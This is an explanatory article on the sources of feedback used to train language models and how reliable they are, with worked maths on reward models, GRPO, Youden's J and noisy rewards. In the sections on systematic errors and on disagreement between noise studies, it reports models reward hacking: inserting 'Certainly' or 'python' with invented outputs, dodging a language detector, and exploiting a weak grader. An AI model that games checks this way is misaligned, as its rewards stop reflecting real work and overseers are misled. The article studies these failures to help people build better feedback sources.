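# Sources of feedback for AI models and how far each can be relied on

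## What a feedback source is and how its judgments reach a model

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but also the writing's errors and prejudices. Developers then correct the model with feedback. A person, a program or another model judges its outputs, and a training procedure uses the judgments to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers can also put a judgment in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, which leaves the weights unchanged.

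*Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) defines feedback as any task-relevant information that reaches a learner, and its source as the agent that generated it. According to *On doctor-patient relationship and feedback interventions*, the education researchers Hattie and Timperley count a book and the learner's own experience as agents, alongside teachers and peers. For a language model, a feedback source is whoever or whatever judges the output.

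In the 2023 survey *Bridging the Gap*, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues describe a human source as a function $h$ that takes an input $x$ and one or more outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and returns feedback $f$. In the simplest case, $f$ is 0 for bad or 1 for good, but it can also be a score, a ranking or a written comment. They acknowledge that using a single function is a simplification, because two people often judge the same output differently.

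The kinds of source in common use are these:

- Raters are people without specialist training in the task who score or compare outputs. Developers often hire them through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.
- Experts have professional or research competence in the task. They usually give more reliable feedback, and they cost a lot more.
- Checkers are programs that judge by fixed rules. A checker might compare a final answer with a reference answer (one known or assumed to be right), run unit tests on code, or verify a formal proof.
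- Graders are language models that score or accept another output, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A language model can also write a critique: feedback in words that says what is wrong and perhaps how to mend it.
- Peers are sources of about the same ability as the learner, usually other models. One model can be both a grader and a peer, since "grader" describes its job and "peer" its ability.
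- The model itself can judge its own output. Pan, Saxon and colleagues, in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey from 2024, call this self-feedback and contrast it with external feedback, which can reveal errors that the model cannot recognise on its own.

### Authority and peer: a distinction from the classroom

The division of feedback sources into authorities and peers comes from education research. Borges and colleagues applied it to language models in their FELT framework (feedback, errors, learner and task), first circulated in 2023. They started from Lipnevich and Panadero's review of 15 influential models of feedback in education. In seven of them, the source is an important characteristic of feedback, and three more distinguish external feedback from feedback that learners give themselves.

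In FELT, feedback has three variables: content, source and timing. Source typically means whether the feedback comes from an authority figure or a peer. According to an appendix, sources such as an expert, an average human, another language model and a rule-based system differ in authority and reliability.

A source can easily have one of these two properties without the other. A pupil knows who the teacher is, for example, and may defer to a teacher who is wrong. Borges and colleagues point out that current language models can identify a source only if the text they receive names it, which makes the source just another piece of content. They suggest that naming the source might change how a model behaves, but they did not test this, and they describe the whole framework as "only theoretically grounded at the moment".

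Even in classrooms, feedback cannot be assumed to help. Borges and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, for the finding that feedback lowered learners' performance in 38% of cases. Its abstract reports an average gain of 0.41 standard deviations across 607 effect sizes and 23,663 observations, and rules out sampling error as an explanation for the harmful cases. In a later meta-analysis of educational settings, *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) found that 17% of 994 effects from 435 studies were negative. They suspect that journals publish negative results less readily, so the true share may be higher.

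Wisniewski and colleagues found that feedback between students had a larger average effect (0.85 standard deviations) than feedback from teachers to students (0.47), which is some evidence against equating authority with effectiveness. However, the figure for feedback between students comes from only eight studies, and they urge caution with it. Their breakdown by content looks more reliable. The average effect was 0.24 for bare reward or punishment, 0.46 for corrective feedback, and 0.99 for feedback that also helps students monitor their own learning.

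None of these figures is a forecast for language models. Feedback seems to harm people partly through where it directs their attention, since Kluger and DeNisi found that it works less well as attention moves from the task towards the self. Borges and colleagues leave emotion and self-regulation out of FELT's account of the learner because they do not think these apply to current models. When feedback makes a model worse, it makes sense to examine the judgments and the procedure that uses them to update the model's weights.

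### From judgment to changed behaviour

Imitation is the simplest route. The source approves some outputs, the developers collect them, and training raises the probability of each approved output $y$ given its input $x$ by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 in this way, on human demonstrations and on model outputs that had received the highest possible rating. The source acts purely as a filter. Outputs that it turned down drop out of the data, and, as Fernandes and colleagues observe, whatever the model could have learned from them goes too.

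Comparisons make use of the losing output as well. A rater sees two answers to the same input and picks the better one. Asking people about every output a model produces during training would cost too much and take too long, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It assigns each answer a number $\hat{h}(x, y)$, and its training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{h}(x, y^+) - \hat{h}(x, y^-)\big),$$

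where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the other, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model scores both answers equally, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it puts the preferred answer two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts that answer two points behind, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore pulls the scores apart in the direction the raters chose.

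Much of the information behind a judgment is lost before it reaches the model. The label "A is better than B" does not show whether A was good or how to improve either answer. Borges and colleagues add that the format hides any bias or disagreement behind the judgment. Once trained, the reward model outputs a single number, which does not show who disagreed.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, receives a reward for it, and becomes more or less likely to produce such answers again. The reward can come from a reward model or directly from a person, a grader or a checker. The classic algorithm, REINFORCE, moves the weights along

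$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The update is the direction in weight space that would make the answer more likely, multiplied by the reward. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, only accepted answers change the weights, and each contributes the same update as imitation would. In this bare form, reinforcement learning is imitation of the model's own accepted answers, with fresh answers drawn as the model changes. Practical algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward so that rejected answers also change the weights.

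Feedback can also reach a model as a critique in its prompt. The model answers, a source writes what is wrong with the answer, and the model tries again with both the answer and the critique in front of it. Pan and colleagues call this post-hoc correction. It needs no access to the model's weights, so it suits closed commercial models. A critique can also include detail that a score cannot. For example, an error message from a code interpreter can identify the line that failed. The improvement lasts only as long as the critique stays in the prompt, but some systems store past feedback and retrieve the relevant entries when a similar input arrives.

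The routes can also be combined, so that written criticism reaches a model's weights through imitation. Fernandes and colleagues describe work in which Scheurer and colleagues collected written feedback on summaries, had a model draft several revisions using that feedback, picked one revision for each summary, and then trained the model on the chosen revisions.

### Reward hacking

Any procedure that raises a source's score will do so by whatever means the model finds, including by exploiting the source's mistakes. Reward hacking occurs when a model gains reward through these mistakes without doing the task better. For example, if a reward model has learned from its raters that long answers tend to win, training against it will lengthen the answers, whether or not the extra length helps anybody. Fernandes and colleagues connect the problem with Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target,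 it ceases to be a good measure".

The usual restraint is a penalty for straying from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

$$\hat{h}(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty subtracts about 0.3 points of reward from an answer that has become 20 times more likely than it was at the start of training. If that answer exploits an error in the reward model that raises its score by a full point, it still gains reward overall. The penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but it applies equally to real improvements and exploited errors.

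Over-optimisation can also occur when the model's weights are left unchanged. Developers can have the model write many candidate answers and show the user only the one with the highest reward-model score. Gao and colleagues, whose study Fernandes and colleagues summarise, found similar levels of over-optimisation with this method and with reinforcement learning.

### One accepted answer in four

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a simple example of how a judgment changes a model's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for its DeepSeekMath model and later used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It is still in use. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) pairs it with a checker that returns 1 if an answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

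For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the source gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group mean $\bar{r}$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Take four answers, of which the source accepts one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The accepted answer lies 0.75 above the mean and each of the others 0.25 below it. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out the standard deviation with the group size as divisor, which gives

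$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433.$$

The accepted answer therefore gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each rejected answer gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Dividing by $G - 1$ instead gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Training makes the accepted answer more likely and the other three less likely, within a cap on how far one update can go. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so if the accepted answer reached the right result through a faulty step, that step also gets +1.73.

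The size of the push depends on how many answers in the group the source accepts:

| Accepted, out of 4 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

When the source judges all four answers the same, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a set-up that uses only samples with a nonzero advantage for its updates. An answer gets the largest push when it is the only one accepted or the only one rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, lists among the biases of GRPO that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

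That bias matters when a source makes mistakes. Suppose all four answers are wrong and the source accepts one of them, a false positive. Correct judgments would have produced four zeros and left the weights unchanged. The false positive instead gives a wrong answer +1.73, the strongest push possible in a group of four. The damage therefore depends on which questions the errors fall on as well as how often they occur, since the same error does more harm on a hard question than on one the model gets right half the time.

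### What authority amounts to in training

The advantage formula has no term for who made a judgment, so a 1 from a mathematics professor changes the weights by the same amount as a 1 from a ten-line string-matching script. In weight training, a source has only the influence its designers give it. They can set that influence through how many judgments the source makes, how much each one counts, and whether they are final.

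The number of judgments from each source matters most when judgments are pooled, as in a reward model. Each comparison adds one term to the loss. If raters supply 900 comparisons and experts 100, the raters contribute nine tenths of the terms, and the reward model's scores will tend to match the raters' judgments where the two groups disagree about similar answers. The experts' competence makes no difference to this unless someone gives their comparisons more weight.

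Under GRPO, giving a source more weight has an effect only when another source scores the same group of answers. If a designer makes an expert's acceptance worth 10 points instead of 1, and the expert is the only source on the question, the change cancels out. GRPO divides each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, and both grow tenfold.

The rule for combining two sources' judgments can determine whether training encourages or discourages an answer, even when the judgments stay the same. Suppose an expert accepts only the first of four answers and a grader accepts only the second. If the designers add the two scores, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the second answer gets an advantage of +1. If the expert's score counts double, the rewards become 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the second answer's advantage falls to +0.30. If any answer the expert rejects earns nothing, regardless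 of the grader's score, the second answer's advantage falls to −0.58.

Written feedback is an exception because it can include the name of its source. If a critique in the prompt opens by naming a senior reviewer, the model can respond to that name. Borges and colleagues expect learning from the prompt to be sensitive to every component of feedback, and imitation to take in only the content. The name can also affect the model's weights, because some developers train models to predict written feedback or to answer with it in context. Any name in that feedback is then part of what the model learns from.

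## Measuring how reliable a source is

How often a source errs depends on the outputs it has to judge, so a useful measurement starts with outputs from the model to be trained:

1. Take questions from the planned training set and have the model answer each one several times.
2. Get a trusted judgment of every answer, for example from an expert or from a far larger set of tests than training could afford.
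3. Have the source judge the same answers without access to the trusted judgments.
4. Count how many of the right answers and how many of the wrong answers the source accepted, and compute J.

J is Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

$$J = \frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all right answers}} - \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}.$$

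A perfect source has a J of 1. A source that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative J.

Two sources of feedback can only be compared on the same answers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained copies of one model against two different graders and measured each grader on answers from the copy trained against it. Because the answers differed, the measurements do not separate the quality of the graders from the quality of the models trained against them, as the researchers acknowledge.

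The trusted judgments need checking too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a set of mathematical answers that earlier researchers had labelled as wrong. Of 20 picked at random, 8 were right. Some had been labelled wrong because the reference gave only one of several valid answers, and others because a program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation. Zhu and Kang had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, checked the labels against these lists, and used GPT-5 to catch differences of notation. They then inspected random samples of 100 by hand and revised the instructions to GPT-5 whenever they found a mistake. The last sample had no mistakes, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the set.

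### A worked example

Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right and 400 wrong, and two sources judge them all:

| | Grader | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 600 | 540 (90%) | 450 (75%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 400 | 120 (30%) | 4 (1%) |
| J | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 84.6% |

The checker has the higher J even though it rejects a quarter of the correct answers, because it accepts almost none of the wrong ones.

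The estimate of J has a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_{\text{right}}} + \frac{b(1-b)}{n_{\text{wrong}}}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of right and wrong answers accepted. For the grader this gives a 95% interval of 0.60 ± 0.05. With 100 answers in the same proportions it would be 0.60 ± 0.16, too wide to rule out that the grader is as good as the checker. Answers to the same question also tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger, and adding questions helps more than adding answers per question.

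*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. It recommends reporting both error rates, or J with an interval, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Both rates can shift as the outputs change.

### Why accuracy and raw agreement mislead

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct, so it depends heavily on the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose the questions are harder and only 100 of the 1,000 answers are right. A source that rejects everything is then correct 900 times, which is an accuracy of 90%, but it gives the model nothing to learn from. Its J is 0, since it accepts 0% of the right answers and 0% of the wrong ones. If the grader and checker keep the error rates from the worked example, they compare with it as follows:

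| On 100 right and 900 wrong answers | Grader | Checker | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0 |

By accuracy, the useless source beats the grader by 18 points.

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict, has the same weakness. Two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random, without reading them, will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

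$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge accepted answers at random at its own overall rate. In the example with 600 right answers, the trusted judge accepts 60% and the grader 66%. By chance they would both accept 0.60 × 0.66 = 39.6% of the time and both reject 0.40 × 0.34 = 13.6%, so $p_e$ is 0.532. The observed agreement is 0.82, so kappa is 0.62.

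Kappa is zero for a source that rejects everything, so it avoids the worst failing of accuracy, but it still changes with the mix of answers. The grader's kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.28 on the harder questions, although its two error rates are the same. The checker's kappa rises from 0.70 to 0.80, while J does not change for either source.

Kappa is most useful when there are no trusted judgments to compare against, because it needs only two judges and treats them alike. A high kappa shows that two raters apply similar standards, but not that those standards are right, since raters who make the same mistakes will also agree.

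### How J affects training

J also has a direct connection to what GRPO does to a model's weights. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived it for a source that returns 1 or 0. Write $a$ for the share of right answers the source accepts and $b$ for the share of wrong ones, as before, and let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The average reward is then

$$q = (1-p)\,a + p\,b.$$

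A reward that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Under GRPO, an accepted answer therefore has an advantage of $(1-q)/\sigma$ and a rejected one has $-q/\sigma$. The source accepts a right answer with probability $a$, which makes the average advantage of right answers

$$a\,\frac{1-q}{\sigma} - (1-a)\,\frac{q}{\sigma} = \frac{a-q}{\sigma}.$$

By the same steps, wrong answers average $(b-q)/\sigma$. Subtracting one from the other removes $q$ from the numerator and leaves

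$$\text{advantage gap} = \frac{a-b}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. For those, the gap is J itself.

For simplicity, suppose every question in the worked example has the same mix of 60% right and 40% wrong answers:

| | Average reward $q$ | $\sigma$ | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
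| Grader | 0.660 | 0.474 | +0.51 | −0.76 | 1.27 |
| Checker | 0.454 | 0.498 | +0.59 | −0.89 | 1.49 |
| Perfect source | 0.600 | 0.490 | +0.82 | −1.22 | 2.04 |

At this point in training, the grader separates right from wrong answers 62% as strongly as a perfect source would, and the checker does so 73% as strongly.

In their simplest model, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for the share of wrong answers over time, where $\eta$ is the size of the training steps:

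$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers shrinks or grows. If J is above 0, the share shrinks towards zero. If J is below 0, it grows towards one. If J is 0, rewards push the model in no consistent direction. In Rad and colleagues' model, a source with a J of 0.3 leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one but takes longer to get there.

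They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. A set of unit tests gave the true verdict, and the experimenters then reversed verdicts at random, at different rates for right and wrong programs. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps the results were as follows:

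| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory, most clearly at −0.1, where the model lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one. The claim that they would, which is part of "rate, not fate", rests on the mathematics, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about it.

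The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite their predictions about late training in support, but those predictions imply the opposite. According to the equation, the wrong share eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the source makes no false negatives, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it makes some. The advantage gap early in training is a better explanation, and it implies that false positives do the most damage while the model is still mostly wrong. If the model solved every problem 12.8% of the time, the gap would be 1.56 for the source that only makes false negatives and 0.68 for the one that only makes false positives. These figures assume very large groups. In the experiment's groups of eight, the source with false negatives would reject all eight programs nearly three quarters of the time, leaving the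 model nothing to learn from, and the gaps would narrow to about 0.75 and 0.60.

The theory depends on several assumptions:

- The source's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Nothing else about the question or the answer matters.
- Groups are large, training steps are small, and the model writes fresh answers at each step.
- The model already gets the question right some of the time. Otherwise training has no right answers to make more likely.
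- Training has no penalty for straying from the starting model. With a penalty, the share of wrong answers settles at a value that depends on J, so random errors also lower the final accuracy.

The last assumption may explain some large losses elsewhere. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues used such a penalty, trained for a fixed number of passes and did not cap the size of updates. Random errors lowered their results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, and restoring the cap in a short test recovered about 6 points.

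### Errors that follow a pattern

Real sources often violate the first assumption. A string-matching script that cannot parse fractions will reject every correct answer written as one, and a grader that gives higher scores to confident openings will do so on every question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right, and systematic otherwise. A model cannot learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to avoid some systematic errors, for example by writing fractions as decimals, and to trigger others, for example by opening confidently. A systematic false positive that the model can learn to trigger is an exploitable error.

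Errors tied to the question can make J misleading even if the model never exploits them. For example, a source might be tested on 100 answers to easy questions, 90 of them right, and 100 answers to hard questions, 10 of them right. If it accepts every answer to the easy questions and rejects every answer to the hard ones, it accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 10 of the 100 wrong ones, for a J of 0.80. But it gives every answer to the same question the same reward, so under GRPO the model learns nothing. It's therefore worth computing J separately for questions of similar difficulty, or for single questions that have enough answers.

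To study errors that depend on the output, Egashira and colleagues used sums with three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could always know the right answer. They built a checker that was perfect except for one deliberate flaw, then used it to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Both initially got about 20% of the sums right. The table shows the share of new sums that each model got right at the first attempt after up to 500 training steps.

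| Flaw in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

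Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models stopped using the formula marker and then learned much as they would have from a perfect checker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo learned to evade the language detector by repeating English words, and after a longer delay both improved at the sums. Egashira and colleagues say random errors had little effect on final performance, but OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half its right answers at random. The experiment doesn't show whether more training would have closed that gap.

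Systematic false positives led to a plateau or a collapse. When the checker accepted answers within a margin of the true value, both models learned to give close answers, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stalled. When the checker rewarded "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly sound working, and their accuracy also levelled off early. When it rewarded "python", they learned to write something that looked like a Python program followed by an invented output. For the sum above, the model gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

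In the "python" run, J was never negative. The checker accepted every right answer, so J was 1 minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which cannot be below 0. Under the theory for random errors, accuracy should have risen or stayed the same. It fell almost to zero because the false positives all went to answers containing the word "python". At the start, those answers always earned a reward, while answers without the word earned one only if they were right, about one time in five. Training therefore favoured the word and the habits that came with it, which in this run included bad arithmetic.

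Egashira and colleagues measured whether a trigger's habits are good or bad by taking the answers that contain it and averaging the advantages that a perfect checker would give them. They call this the conditional advantage. They then trained a separate model for each of several dozen three-word triggers, and found that the outcome depended on the conditional advantage together with how often the untrained model already used the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

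| Phrase the checker accepts | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The model that could earn a reward by using the phrase "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without giving an answer. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers, but it was rare, and the model stopped using it before it could spread. Phrases that tended to accompany right answers spread whether they were common or rare, and accuracy plateaued.

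The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't reveal any of this. Egashira and colleagues showed this most clearly with the checker that accepts answers close to the true value. They cut its margin in half, so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value. The new checker accepted only some of the wrong answers that the old one would have accepted, so it started with a lower false positive rate. Training still went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that errors on one side push the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. An initial error rate measures how often the untrained model triggers a flaw, but not how easily the model can learn to trigger it more often or what else it learns in the process.

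Whether an error is exploitable depends on the model as well as the source. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so a checker that wrongly accepted "python" answers had no effect on it. It also matters how consistently the error occurs. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, neither of the original models exploited it, and both learned almost normally. These results come from small models on one arithmetic task with planted flaws, although the same three outcomes appeared in a run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo.

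### Why studies disagree about noise

Several researchers have concluded that training tolerates a lot of error. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions and still saw large gains. Gupta and Joshi report that in that experiment Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When Lv and colleagues reversed half the rewards, J was 0 and the model failed to learn, as the theory predicts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less error. It collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

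Plesner and colleagues explain why reversing a whole group of rewards does so little harm. If the source accepts one answer in four, reversing all four rewards only flips the signs of the advantages, from +1.73 and −0.58 to −1.73 and +0.58. If this happens with probability $f$, an answer whose correct advantage is $A$ receives an average advantage of $(1-f)A - fA = (1-2f)A$. When 20% of groups are reversed, the average advantage keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. Reversing single answers at random can instead change the ranking within a group, and dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies some of these mistakes.

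Plesner and colleagues saw this difference when they trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. At a 10% error rate, the best score on 90 held-out problems was 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with single answers reversed, against 0.900 with no errors. With whole groups reversed, average scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the error-free run up to an error rate of 20%. The paper's title overstates these results. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and only two runs tested single-answer errors. Plesner and colleagues say they have not established a tolerance threshold.

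Their errors also changed from pass to pass, because the program decided at random whether to reverse the rewards each time the model met a question. A question judged wrongly on one pass was usually judged correctly on the next. A wrong reference answer causes the same errors on every pass. Every right answer to its question is rejected, and the same wrong answer is accepted each time the model gives it, so J for that question can only be zero or negative.

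Zhu and Kang studied lasting errors of this kind by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems left after their cleaning, each labeled with a wrong answer the model had produced. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other competition problems. The wrong labels worked no better than rewarding any answer in the required format. The model could easily match these labels because they were its own mistakes, and it earned 149% more reward on them than on the correct labels.

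Human labeling errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries and had to correct 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

The disagreement is partly about words. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when 40% of rewards were wrong, and they call that tolerable. Zhu and Kang lost a little over 3 points on the same test when half the labels were wrong, and they call noisy data destructive. The models and training procedures differ, so the two losses aren't strictly comparable, but they are hardly evidence of opposite effects. A wrong label can even do less harm than a reversed reward, because it rewards only one wrong answer, while a reversed reward rewards all of them. The more important difference for someone choosing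 a source is that fresh random errors tend to average out with further training, while a wrong label keeps reinforcing the same mistake.

Errors from actual graders can be worse than either. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 30-billion-parameter grader, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, its best score was 0.704, which then fell to 0.652 while the grader's rewards kept rising. Both graders accepted over 90% of right answers, but a larger share of the answers the smaller grader accepted were wrong. This looks like reward hacking, although Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each grader and did not identify what the model had exploited.

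Gupta and Joshi reach much the same conclusion from their 58 studies. The kind of damage an error does depends on whether a model can find and reproduce it, and the amount of damage depends on the error rate. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Gains from random rewards

That warning matters most for a result that J seems unable to explain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Such rewards have a J of 0, so the model should learn nothing from them. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 nevertheless rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen model's release.

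Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the cap on the size of each update. They argue that the cap limits increases and decreases unequally, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. This Qwen model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. If Qwen had memorised the answers, random rewards might help it recall them. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the effect of the cap is too small for the model to learn from, and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. They conclude that the model's existing ability must explain the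 result. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and caps.

Zhu and Kang's objection to Shao and colleagues applies to the gains reported from training on wrong labels, many of which Zhu and Kang found were right. It doesn't affect the separate result for random rewards. Zhu and Kang did train on random numbers as reference answers, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. But random reference answers differ from random rewards because almost no answer matches them, so nearly all are rejected. On the rare occasions when a wrong answer does match, it is probably the only one accepted in its group, and training reinforces it as strongly as possible.

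A higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a feedback source was good. Gupta and Joshi recommend training one comparison model on random rewards and another on rewards for format alone. They also recommend using more than one family of models and testing on problems published after the models were trained. If random rewards produce most of the gain, little of it can be attributed to the feedback source.

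## Using human raters, users and experts

Much of the feedback that language models receive comes originally from people. Even when a reward model or a grader scores the outputs, developers have usually trained it on human judgments or checked it against them. The quality of those judgments depends on whom the developers ask, what they ask, how much time they allow for each judgment, how many people judge each output, and what happens when they disagree.

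### Whom to ask and what to ask

Raters are easy to hire in large numbers, and they can judge whether an answer is clear or follows a simple instruction. Users judge answers to their own questions at almost no cost to the developer, but the developer can't control who responds, how carefully, or why. Experts can judge the substance of specialised work, but they are hard to find. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of professional work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, that OpenAI built with people from 44 occupations. Task writers needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants, and the average expert had 14 years of experience.

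A score is the simplest kind of feedback to ask for. Fernandes and colleagues warn that reducing a complex output to one number can be hard and ill-defined, and that scores don't distinguish well between outputs of similar quality. People also use scales differently, and many give mostly middling scores.

Raters who compare answers don't need a rating scale. A judge who ranks $m$ answers supplies $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, so a ranking of six answers gives 15, although ranking gets harder as the list grows. Comparisons give every losing answer the same label, even though losing answers can differ a lot in quality. Patwardhan and colleagues took work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's and asked other experts to rate it. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". In about 29% of ratings, the experts judged the work bad or catastrophic (catastrophic in roughly 3%),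 and in 23% they judged it better than the professional's after all.

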